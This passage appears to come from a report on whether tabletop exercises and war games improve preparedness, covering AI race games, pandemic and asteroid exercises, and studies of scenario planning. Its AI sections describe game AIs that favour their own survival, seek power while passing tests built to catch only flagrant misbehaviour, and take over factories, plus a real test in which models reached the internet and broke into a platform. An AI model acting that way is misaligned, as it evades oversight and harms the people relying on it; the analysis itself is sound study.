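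Agreements to slow down or share development were rare. When there was one, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. Games tended to go better if governments cooperated early or if teams paused development before reaching the top of the tree. But no team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many of the players worked on AI safety or were training to do so. This may be partly because the game was nearly over, so a team that waited would give up its chance to win and have no later years in which to benefit from its caution.

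The study does not report how many games showed most of these patterns. The facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence depends on memory, and dramatic endings are easier to remember. The three facilitators also shared lessons throughout, so their accounts are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

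The players weren't typical of government staff either. Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Another 22 were for university and training courses, academics or student groups. Think tanks and charities accounted for seven, AI companies for four and insurers for two. The list has no category for government departments, though three games come under "other".

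The facilitators believe the game can greatly change what players think. They say it made rapid change from AI seem possible to people who might have dismissed the idea, and taught players that other people's plans can defeat their own. Players in the same room were also often more engaged and creative than those online. These are impressions from during and just after play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate study by Lara Mani and others, still forthcoming in 2024, that uses surveys and interviews with players. It would be better evidence, especially if it also measured players' views before the game.

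The 2024 study documents the facilitators' change of mind better than anyone else's. They became much more worried that an AI race would lead to war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, because they thought this far better than a global catastrophe.

### The AI Futures Project's tabletop

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous, and the group's tabletop exercise lets players find others. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes one game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played the US president, the president's chief of staff and others with influence over AI, and one player represented the entire AI safety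 community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI advanced at the pace of the written scenario.

Adler played the AI. A roll of the dice set its values, because the designers believe nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers want. The roll produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The other players were therefore uncertain about the AI, as they would be in life. As in the eruption exercise, the dice also stop the organisers from choosing the ending, although the designers still decide which values are possible and how likely each is. Adler points out another limit, that no human can plan as well as a superintelligent machine.

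A player in two variants has described how the starting assumptions changed the result. In the first, the US government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humanity won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent one, the American government and companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

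The player attributed the outcome to bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, China accepted almost any terms because otherwise it would probably lose the race. When China wanted a pause, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead in computing power. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they feared the United States. An official could learn from this that an agreement may depend on which country proposes it, which is easy to miss when writing a model treaty.

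But each result comes from a single game. The AI's goals are drawn anew for each game, so an unlucky draw may also have contributed to the second result. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and another person who was there thought China should have played more aggressively. The AI in that game wanted power but kept to some ethical limits, and the American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. This is a useful warning for people who design such tests, even if the rest of the story is unlikely.

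The game made an impression on the people who wrote these accounts, and Adler credits it with a change of mind. But people who found a game dull seldom write about it, so the accounts cannot show how often the game changes minds.

### Legislators and company leaders

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played a war game against an AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, organised the exercise and describes it in *Red Kraken*. A bipartisan group played the American government in a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. An AI agent played the Chinese government, using Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the exercise for the technology news site Nextgov in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

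Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or data, such as the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The legislators spread their defences widely. The AI agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then also attacked commercial logistics companies, and finally the undefended AI software that the military's suppliers use to schedule cargo.

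CSIS concludes that China could delay an American deployment by corrupting the data behind decisions, without doing much permanent damage. This is plausible, but the token rule favours an attacker who concentrates tokens on a few targets. If each side had 20 tokens and the defender put two on each target, the attacker could win four targets by putting five on each. Under this rule, any attacker, whether a person, an AI or a simple program, will exploit a thin defence it can see or predict. The agent's moves resembled past Chinese operations, but it had learned from those operations, and one game is not enough to show that it can predict Beijing's choices.

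For training, the choice of players may matter more than the AI opponent. Members of Congress, unlike most of RAND's analysts, can change laws and budgets. CSIS urges them to fund more games against AI agents, renew a law on sharing information about cyberattacks and test draft bills against an AI opponent. CSIS does not report whether the game changed the legislators' views. The passage of a bill would not settle the question, since one that CSIS recommends dates from June, a month before the game. A new amendment about logistics software, sponsored by a legislator who had played, would be better evidence.

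By October 2026, senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them after an AI catastrophe, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack on something like banking or the internet. In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) compares the sessions to Pentagon war games. Rehearsing for a political backlash is useful to a company, but it is different from practising how to prevent the cyberattack or help the government contain it.

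### Do designers get their own assumptions back?

The results of these exercises may mostly reflect their designers' assumptions. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also report that China can nationalise AI companies more easily than the United States can, but the rules require an American team that tries it to pass an extra check for opposition in Congress or the courts.

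The dice rules also make races end badly more often, even if every team is equally careful. When several teams deploy the most advanced AI, each rolls separately for safety, and a single failure is enough for a bad ending. If each team has a 70 per cent chance of success, the game ends well 70 per cent of the time when one team deploys, 49 per cent when two do, and 34 per cent when three do.

Players bring their own assumptions. The facilitators noticed that teams playing China usually took AI safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, and behaved more consistently. Most players came from Europe and the United States and felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this is evidence of how Western players imagine China and very weak evidence about the Chinese government. In the second AI Futures variant, AIs gained much of their influence through persuasion, and the player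 who described the game was unsure whether real AIs would be that persuasive.

The same problem affects RAND's results. Many Robot Insurgency players thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but the designers had written a scenario in which the agents had already spread around the world. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for funding work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. Even so, people who design and fund such exercises probably take the danger more seriously than most officials do.

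Girven describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness, not prediction. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee AGI's effects well enough to make most of the policy in advance, so American policy will probably develop through crises. Officials can still learn from an invented crisis what information and powers they would lack. On this view, the designers need to show only that a government would want to know how to disconnect AI agents that had taken over factories, not that such a takeover could happen.

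This answer works well for findings about laws, communications and who is in charge, but less well for findings about whether a response would succeed or whether races lead to war. It also doesn't cover exercises meant to change beliefs. One of the two stated purposes of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and its designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality so that players would consider the possibility. If players left more worried, that would show only that the game had worked as intended.

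Events since then have supported some of the assumptions. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that actual progress had been closer to their deliberately fast timetable than to their own expectations, so players who came to expect faster progress had moved in the right direction. In July 2026, CSIS recounts, OpenAI revealed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This makes it easier to believe RAND's premise that AI agents could attack systems without being ordered to. But those models were still trying to complete their test, and the incident is not evidence that agents could seize the world's factories within a week.

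Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own games so that researchers can compare the results. An organiser can also start with a single scenario and change one assumption at a time. In Robot Insurgency, for example, some groups could face agents that spread in a week and others agents that take six months. If groups in both versions cannot work out who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the speed of the agents is not the reason. Speed probably is the reason if only the groups facing the faster agents think the situation is hopeless.

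## Did pandemic and asteroid exercises change preparedness?

Unlike exercises about advanced AI, pandemic exercises have faced a real test, Covid-19. The disease reached Britain a little over three years after a large national exercise, and the United States months after one. A British public inquiry has since compared what officials learned from exercises with what they did about it.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

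On 22 and 23 June 2001, mostly former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, to play the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. The forerunner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran the exercise with CSIS and two other institutes. In the center's account of the scenario, doctors confirm smallpox in Oklahoma City while tensions are rising over Taiwan, and within thirteen days the disease reaches 25 states and 15 other countries. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 285 million people. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* reports that federal and state authorities soon quarrelled over who would get the vaccine and who could order isolation. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played the governor in the exercise and refused to let the federal government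 turn the states into "leper colonies".

The organisers built Dark Winter to examine the problems that senior policymakers would face, according to the abstract of O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby's *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They also wanted to persuade officials. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that advocates of biodefence had to convince officials of a threat that had never occurred and whose likelihood was almost impossible to assess. A month after the exercise, Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

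Few people took much notice of the exercise until 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney then watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. That November, the US government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, enough, with its other supplies, to cover the whole population.

Dark Winter plausibly influenced this order, since the exercise had dramatised exactly this shortage and the vice president had seen it. The letters that killed five Americans that autumn contained anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, so they alone do not explain the heavy spending on smallpox. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. Donald Henderson, who had led the global eradication of smallpox and founded the Hopkins centre, was also advising the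 health department by late 2001 and could have made the same argument without a game. Dark Winter probably made the shortage vivid to a few powerful people at the right moment, but nobody has shown that the order would have been smaller without it.

The scenario may also have taught the wrong lesson. The designers drew on a smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia, and Barrett, an anthropologist, objects that they ignored who had caught the disease there. Most were Kosovan Albanians in marginalised communities with little public health infrastructure, which made the outbreak harder to control. If smallpox would spread more slowly in Oklahoma, the players felt overwhelmed partly because the designers had chosen that outbreak as their model.

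### Exercise Cygnus

From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local services and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. They worked from their usual offices where they could, contacted each other by phone and email, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, by which time the government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it.

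Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which the agency finished in July 2017, contains 22 detailed lessons. The agency thought the command structure was sound but the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organisations had no plan, or one so new that nobody had trained on it. Local responders relied on fading memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They also questioned whether the social care system could support the patients hospitals planned to discharge to free up beds.

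The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, describes what happened next. In February 2017, a committee of ministers agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work the next month, but its work plan left out all three. The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to hear that a board was in charge of the work.

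By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The government had partially addressed six and was still working on the other eight, according to a government analysis that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released. In the UK Government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020), ministers assured the public that actions on all 22 had been "taken forward", which could be true even if many of those actions were unfinished.

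Cygnus did have one clear result. It exposed a need for emergency powers, and officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill in response. In March 2020 they turned the bill into the Coronavirus Act, which among other things let recently retired health staff return to work quickly. The health department had studied the necessary legal changes before Cygnus, so the bill was not solely a result of the exercise. Still, few exercises of any kind have produced a finding that can be traced so clearly to a document that a government used in the real emergency.

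Social care fared much worse. Exercises had repeatedly shown its weakness, but the work to expand its capacity was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. The Covid Inquiry later found that poor local planning contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care (Martin Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*).

The Inquiry judged that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises as a whole. Completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus alone would have helped less, because that exercise concerned influenza and started too late in the simulated outbreak for players to practise stopping the virus. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

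In February 2016, health officials in London held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and these two were never completed. After its own MERS outbreak, South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it in January 2020.

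These lessons were already known before 2016. In June 2003, after the first British case of severe acute respiratory syndrome, Exercise Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the need for a care homes strategy. British officials had therefore been warned, and a better scenario or more realistic injects would not have solved their main problem. The Inquiry concluded that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which became "an end in themselves".

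The Inquiry knew which warnings had come true, and it did not have to decide in 2018 whether to assign more civil servants to a flu board or to a disorderly exit from the European Union. But several later exercises repeated the 2003 findings, so officials who had doubted them had reason to reconsider even without hindsight.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its exercise much closer to the pandemic. Crimson Contagion consisted of four events between January and August 2019, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). It began with a tabletop exercise for the department's staff and ended with a four-day exercise that included other federal bodies, states, cities, companies and charities. In the scenario, tourists leaving China spread H7N9, a bird flu that has started to pass easily between people. By the time authorities declare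 a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expect 110 million Americans to fall ill.

The department's draft assessment showed that the country was not ready. The Trump administration then did little about many of the lessons, according to a New York Times investigation that HuffPost summarised. The draft also recorded some successes, such as a national conference call that helped federal agencies agree on what to tell the public.

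H7N9 flu had been infecting people in China since 2013, so it was an obvious choice for a flu planner, which makes the exercise's resemblance to Covid-19 less surprising. The exercise was valuable for what it revealed about American government, but the warning came very late. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and doctors in Wuhan were seeing the new disease by December. No department can build mask factories in two months, so it is unfair to blame the exercise for the mask shortages of 2020. But officials could still have used the findings in January and February to settle which agency would lead, which takes much less time.

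Few outsiders could have pressed them to do so, because the draft was marked "for official use only". HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) came out that September, after a freedom of information request in May.

### Pegasus and Polaris

Britain held its next big pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, nine years after Cygnus. It covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, with one day for each phase (18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025), according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), a record of parliamentary business. Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that each phase mobilised 6,000 professionals.

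The design addressed several of the Inquiry's criticisms. Players could try to contain the virus, which was not influenza. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, had joined Cygnus, but even the rehearsal for this exercise included 17. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that these forums complained of inconsistent guidance and too few resources, and that the organisers planned to use this feedback to design the main exercise.

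The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* followed in March 2026 and lists early findings from Pegasus among its foundations. It replaced the 2011 flu strategy, which Public Health England had suggested reviewing after Cygnus. According to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the new strategy, and the government intends to complete the improvements in England by 2030. National Health Executive reports that they include services for mass testing and contact tracing and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals. It is hard to tell what Pegasus contributed, because the government had promised the strategy in its reply to the Inquiry, which had already called for testing and tracing that could expand quickly.

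Publishing the lessons has taken longer than the Inquiry wanted. It recommended a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. In December 2025 a health minister would only promise the Pegasus report "in due course", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). The government later set a date of winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three days, because the report will also cover a fourth phase, on recovery, which was due to take place in the summer of 2026. Local planners therefore have to wait until after that phase for the lessons about containment.

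The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) still described the country as "underprepared". Its main criticism was that resilience plans deal with one emergency at a time, when several could happen together or trigger one another. Operation Yellowhammer had shown a similar weakness, because preparing for one emergency stopped preparation for another.

The World Health Organization (WHO) started its own series of exercises in April 2025. In Exercise Polaris, more than 15 countries and over 20 regional agencies, networks and other partners spent two days responding to a fictional virus (WHO, 2025). The exercise tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, a scheme for coordinating emergency staff and sending them across borders. WHO published a framework for the corps that June. Polaris II, in April 2026, was larger, with more than 600 experts from 26 countries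 and areas. WHO (2026) describes it as building on recommendations that countries made after the first exercise.

One participant, Rosana Aguirre of Paraguay's health ministry, said that the Americas needed faster public warnings and more consistent community surveillance, and that both would take political will and lasting funds. PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity*, which quotes her, promises an after-action report with recommendations for each country. WHO was already developing the corps before the first exercise, so the framework is weak evidence that the exercise changed anything. Growing attendance doesn't show that countries can help each other faster either, but WHO could test this by timing the same request for medical staff in every round.

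### Asteroid exercises

NASA and FEMA have held five tabletop exercises on asteroid impacts. The same office runs them and writes after-action reports, which should make the rounds comparable, but the last two differed a good deal.

| | Fourth exercise | Fifth exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 23–24 February 2022 | 2–3 April 2024 |
| Asteroid | Small | Most likely 100 to 320 metres across |
| Warning | Six months | 14 years |
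| Players | Federal, state and local officials | Federal officials and international partners |
| Part of the crisis covered | Four moments, up to an impact in North Carolina | One moment, long before a possible impact |

NASA's *TTX5 quicklook report* says the 2022 after-action report led to "investments and actions" on some of the gaps it had identified. This is the most direct claim of institutional change by any of these organisers, but it is NASA's assessment of its own work.

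Players in the 2024 asteroid exercise found ten major gaps. SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) reports that neither the United States nor the international community had adequately defined how to decide on a response to a threatening asteroid. This does not necessarily mean that the 2022 exercise failed, because its scenario gave players six months' warning rather than 14 years. An official who can evacuate a town within six months may not know who would approve a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid 14 years away. Changing the scenario helps players discover new problems, but it makes it hard to tell whether they have made progress on the old ones.

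Lindley Johnson, a former head of planetary defence at NASA, said the largest gap was that astronomers have not yet found all the asteroids. NASA was already building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for them, so the exercise didn't prompt the project, though it may have helped protect its budget.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 provided a mild real test soon afterwards. In early 2025, astronomers briefly put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent, before new observations ruled out an impact. The international warning network issued a formal notice, as its procedures required, but those procedures predated both exercises. The danger passed before anyone had to decide on a deflection mission, the step that players in 2024 had found undefined.

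### What reviews of health exercises measured

Single cases can mislead, and although health agencies run many exercises, few studies have measured the right things to show whether they generally work. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* narrowed 5,578 search results to 123 papers on health exercises, only ten of which reported an evaluation.

The 2025 rapid review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* covers 15 articles, ten of which each describe a single exercise and its results. One of the more thorough is a 2019 study of a virtual tabletop exercise about emergencies involving children. Its researchers used independent observers and surveyed participants before the exercise, after it, and again one month and six months later. Even this design relies heavily on self-reports, and six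 months is a short follow-up for a hazard that may not arrive for decades.

Other evaluations measure only participants' satisfaction. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after a series of WHO tabletop exercises on respiratory pandemics, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". They had just taken part in an exercise with colleagues, and no emergency had yet tested whether they were right.

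*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa* provides the evidence closest to real performance. Countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to swine flu in 2009. Their report is encouraging because it followed a real pandemic, but neighbours who choose to exercise together probably cooperate better anyway. Participants in the study's exercises gave their lowest ratings to the ability to identify key gaps. Officials often hold exercises to find such gaps, and the British record suggests that players may be restating ones they already know about.

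The evidence is thin partly because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, with many anecdotes of improvement but little systematic data. Covid-19 struck nearly every country at once, which gave researchers many cases to compare. But countries also differed in wealth, population age, geography and politics, and any of these differences could hide the effect of an exercise.

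### Why lessons stall, and what has helped

Exercises usually end with a list of actions for other people to take, but nobody decided who should take those from Alice. The follow-up to Cygnus had a board, a work plan and a deadline, but not enough money or staff. In August 2017 the head of the government's civil contingencies team warned the national security adviser of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". Officials had also paused preparations at least 32 times since 2009 to deal with more urgent events, so Yellowhammer was an extreme case of a common practice. Its benefits included better knowledge of supply chains and about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy in the pandemic.

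Lessons can also stall while one organisation waits for another. The Welsh government's flu board held back because the board in London had not yet updated the 2011 strategy. Staff turnover makes these problems worse, because new officials inherit a list of lessons without having seen the exercise that produced it.

Secrecy kept the lessons from people who had strong reasons to act on them. The Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, obtained the Cygnus report only through another body's legal action in 2020. Only in 2022 did it learn that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Private care home operators, whose residents were at great risk, could not learn from Cygnus either.

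The lessons that officials carried out tended to be specific and to have an obvious owner. A bill is a good example, because government lawyers know how to draft one and can tell when it is finished. After Ebola reached Britain, an exercise in March 2015 tested the four hospital centres that would take such patients. Each could manage one patient but not several. The health service soon started a programme for dangerous infections and opened four units for airborne diseases, usually with two beds each. The Inquiry counts this as a notable success for small outbreaks. However, the health service started the programme mainly for fear of MERS and bird flu, and only partly because of the exercise. Eight beds also cost much less than spare capacity across the social care system.

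Planetary defence has had a different advantage, in that the people who write an after-action report are likely to still be there when the next exercise begins. This is because NASA set up a permanent office for planetary defence in 2016, and an official on loan from FEMA helps to plan the exercises.

For Britain, the Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside experts to challenge the planners, published action plans that name who will do each task, and a single online archive of reports. Nobody has yet shown that these arrangements lead to more finished work. The Pentagon's neglected repository of wargames and the long wait for the Pegasus report suggest that archives and deadlines can fail in practice. Since November 2025 the Cabinet Office has kept a public dashboard, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*, that tracks each of the Inquiry's recommendations.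 A similar page for the lessons of Pegasus would make it harder to describe unfinished work as "taken forward". The organisers of the next exercise could also start with problems Pegasus left unresolved, for example by asking ministers where hospitals would send their discharged patients that night.

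## Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

If an exercise leaves staff worse at judging what is likely, a government can act on all its lessons and still prepare for the wrong thing. Few researchers have tested whether this happens. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement and found three, all with students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). Two of the three had reached opposite conclusions.

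### How to score a judgement

The early experiments mostly measured confidence. Testing whether people's judgement has improved also requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible outcome, the researcher takes the forecaster's probability, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

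Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90 per cent likely. The forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way.

Averaged over many forecasts, the score rewards two skills. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10 per cent chance and 25 of them happen, the gap is 0.15, and its square (0.0225) counts against the forecaster. The other is resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A volcanologist who gives every volcano the same worldwide average chance of erupting could be perfectly calibrated but would not help a mayor decide whether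 to evacuate.

Brier scores are much less useful for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance each year, and one official estimates 1 per cent and another 0.1 per cent. In a year without the disaster, they score 0.0002 and 0.000002. Even over thousands of years, the second official's average score would be worse by only about 0.00016, although that official's estimate is ten times too low. Evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from more common events.

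### Experiments with students

The earliest of the three experiments appeared in Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students picked figures related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's market share. For each figure, they gave a best estimate for a future date and a range they thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value. When they answered again after a simulated scenario exercise, they gave wider ranges.

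Wider ranges are an improvement if the first ones were too narrow. People's ranges usually are, in that they contain the truth less often than people expect. But Schoemaker reported how wide the ranges were, not how often they contained the truth. He also had no control group of students who answered twice without doing the exercise in between.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that used none.

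These results may conflict less than they seem to. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the control group or from Schoemaker's students knowing more about what they were forecasting. The studies also used different measures, and a person who widens a range can reasonably feel surer that the truth lies inside it.

In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or none. Scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might approve a vaccine that "protects 90 per cent of people" but reject one that "fails in 10 per cent". The students who used scenarios also rated their own decisions as better. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues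 (2023) doubt that the results carry over to working strategists, because neither the students nor their simplified task closely resembled real strategists and their work.

Studies in workplaces have been even less decisive. Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, gave 11 staff of a manufacturer and 36 students ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, then repeated the task with a new pair. The second time, 28 of the 47 also saw how each concept might fare in two future scenarios. Their self-ratings changed more favourably than the others' on six of seven aspects of decision quality, such as taking account of uncertainty, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

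Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people in ten organisations before and after scenario projects. Afterwards, participants reported relying more on intuition, including hunches and a sense of what felt right. This is a doubtful gain for staff who govern catastrophic risks, because Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition only where the expert has been able to learn from experience, and these staff have few catastrophes to learn from.

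### Transport experts and the next 30 years

To get evidence from practitioners, Phadnis and colleagues studied three workshops at American transport agencies, where invited experts judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. The experts included company owners, logistics executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice.

A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, giving each group a similar mix of businesspeople and officials. In the morning, each group studied only its own scenario. Every expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, vetoed up to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again.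 After lunch, the groups compared their results and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The experts then answered the original questions a third time.

Many of the experts' judgements changed over the day, but their overall confidence barely did, so there is no sign here that scenario planning reduces overconfidence. In Study I, at a state transport department, 55.1 per cent of 343 judgements changed. The experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgements beforehand and 157 afterwards. In Study II, at a seaport, 69.5 per cent of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

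The agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so the researchers could not have a control group. Without one, the percentages are hard to interpret, because people who answer the same questions twice in a week rarely give identical answers, and the researchers counted even a one-step shift in confidence as a change. The seaport's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, which could by itself explain why more judgements changed at the seaport.

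Chance is much less likely to explain the direction of the changes. By the end of the morning at the seaport, experts had changed 62 judgements about investments that their group found useful in its scenario. Of these, 63 per cent had become more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. Investments that a group found wasteful lost support in a similar way.

This is good evidence that a scenario can change an expert's mind, but it is also a little worrying. The experts were supposed to be advising on the next 30 years, but the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert given one with booming ports had learned nothing about whether ports would boom. Some may have noticed a real strength or weakness in an investment that they had missed. But if they simply came to treat the scenario as a forecast, players in tabletop exercises have the same problem,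 and most of those exercises use only one scenario. The article reports this effect for the morning only, so it is unclear whether comparing scenarios in the afternoon removed it.

Experts were less likely to change judgements they had been certain of. At the seaport, they changed 37 per cent of these judgements during the morning, compared with 71 per cent overall. Part of the gap is an artefact of the scale, because someone already at the top cannot become more confident.

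Study III, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose one of four strategies, from building specific projects to simply allocating money. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share favouring the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

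Keeping options open makes sense when several futures are possible, as with the pilot factory in the food-shock example, but a flexible plan is not always better. Phadnis and colleagues note that American roads were in such poor condition that many experts may have wanted immediate repairs whatever the future held. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each strategy was, so after a day discussing uncertainty, some experts may have given the answer the organisers seemed to want. The 351 answers came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the significance tests suggest.

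### How stories inflate probabilities

The most discouraging evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes how Tetlock asked experts to imagine many different futures for Canada, which might have broken up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that never happened.

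The fictional agriculture ministry illustrates how this happens. An analyst starts by giving a 20 per cent chance that a major exporter will ban grain sales next year. A facilitator then asks for four stories about how a ban could come about. In one, a prime minister who is losing an election sees bread queues on the evening news and closes the ports the next morning. The analyst gives this story 10 per cent, thinking that a modest figure for something so easy to picture. The analyst also gives 10 per cent each to the stories about a war and a trade dispute, and 15 per cent to the one about a failed harvest.

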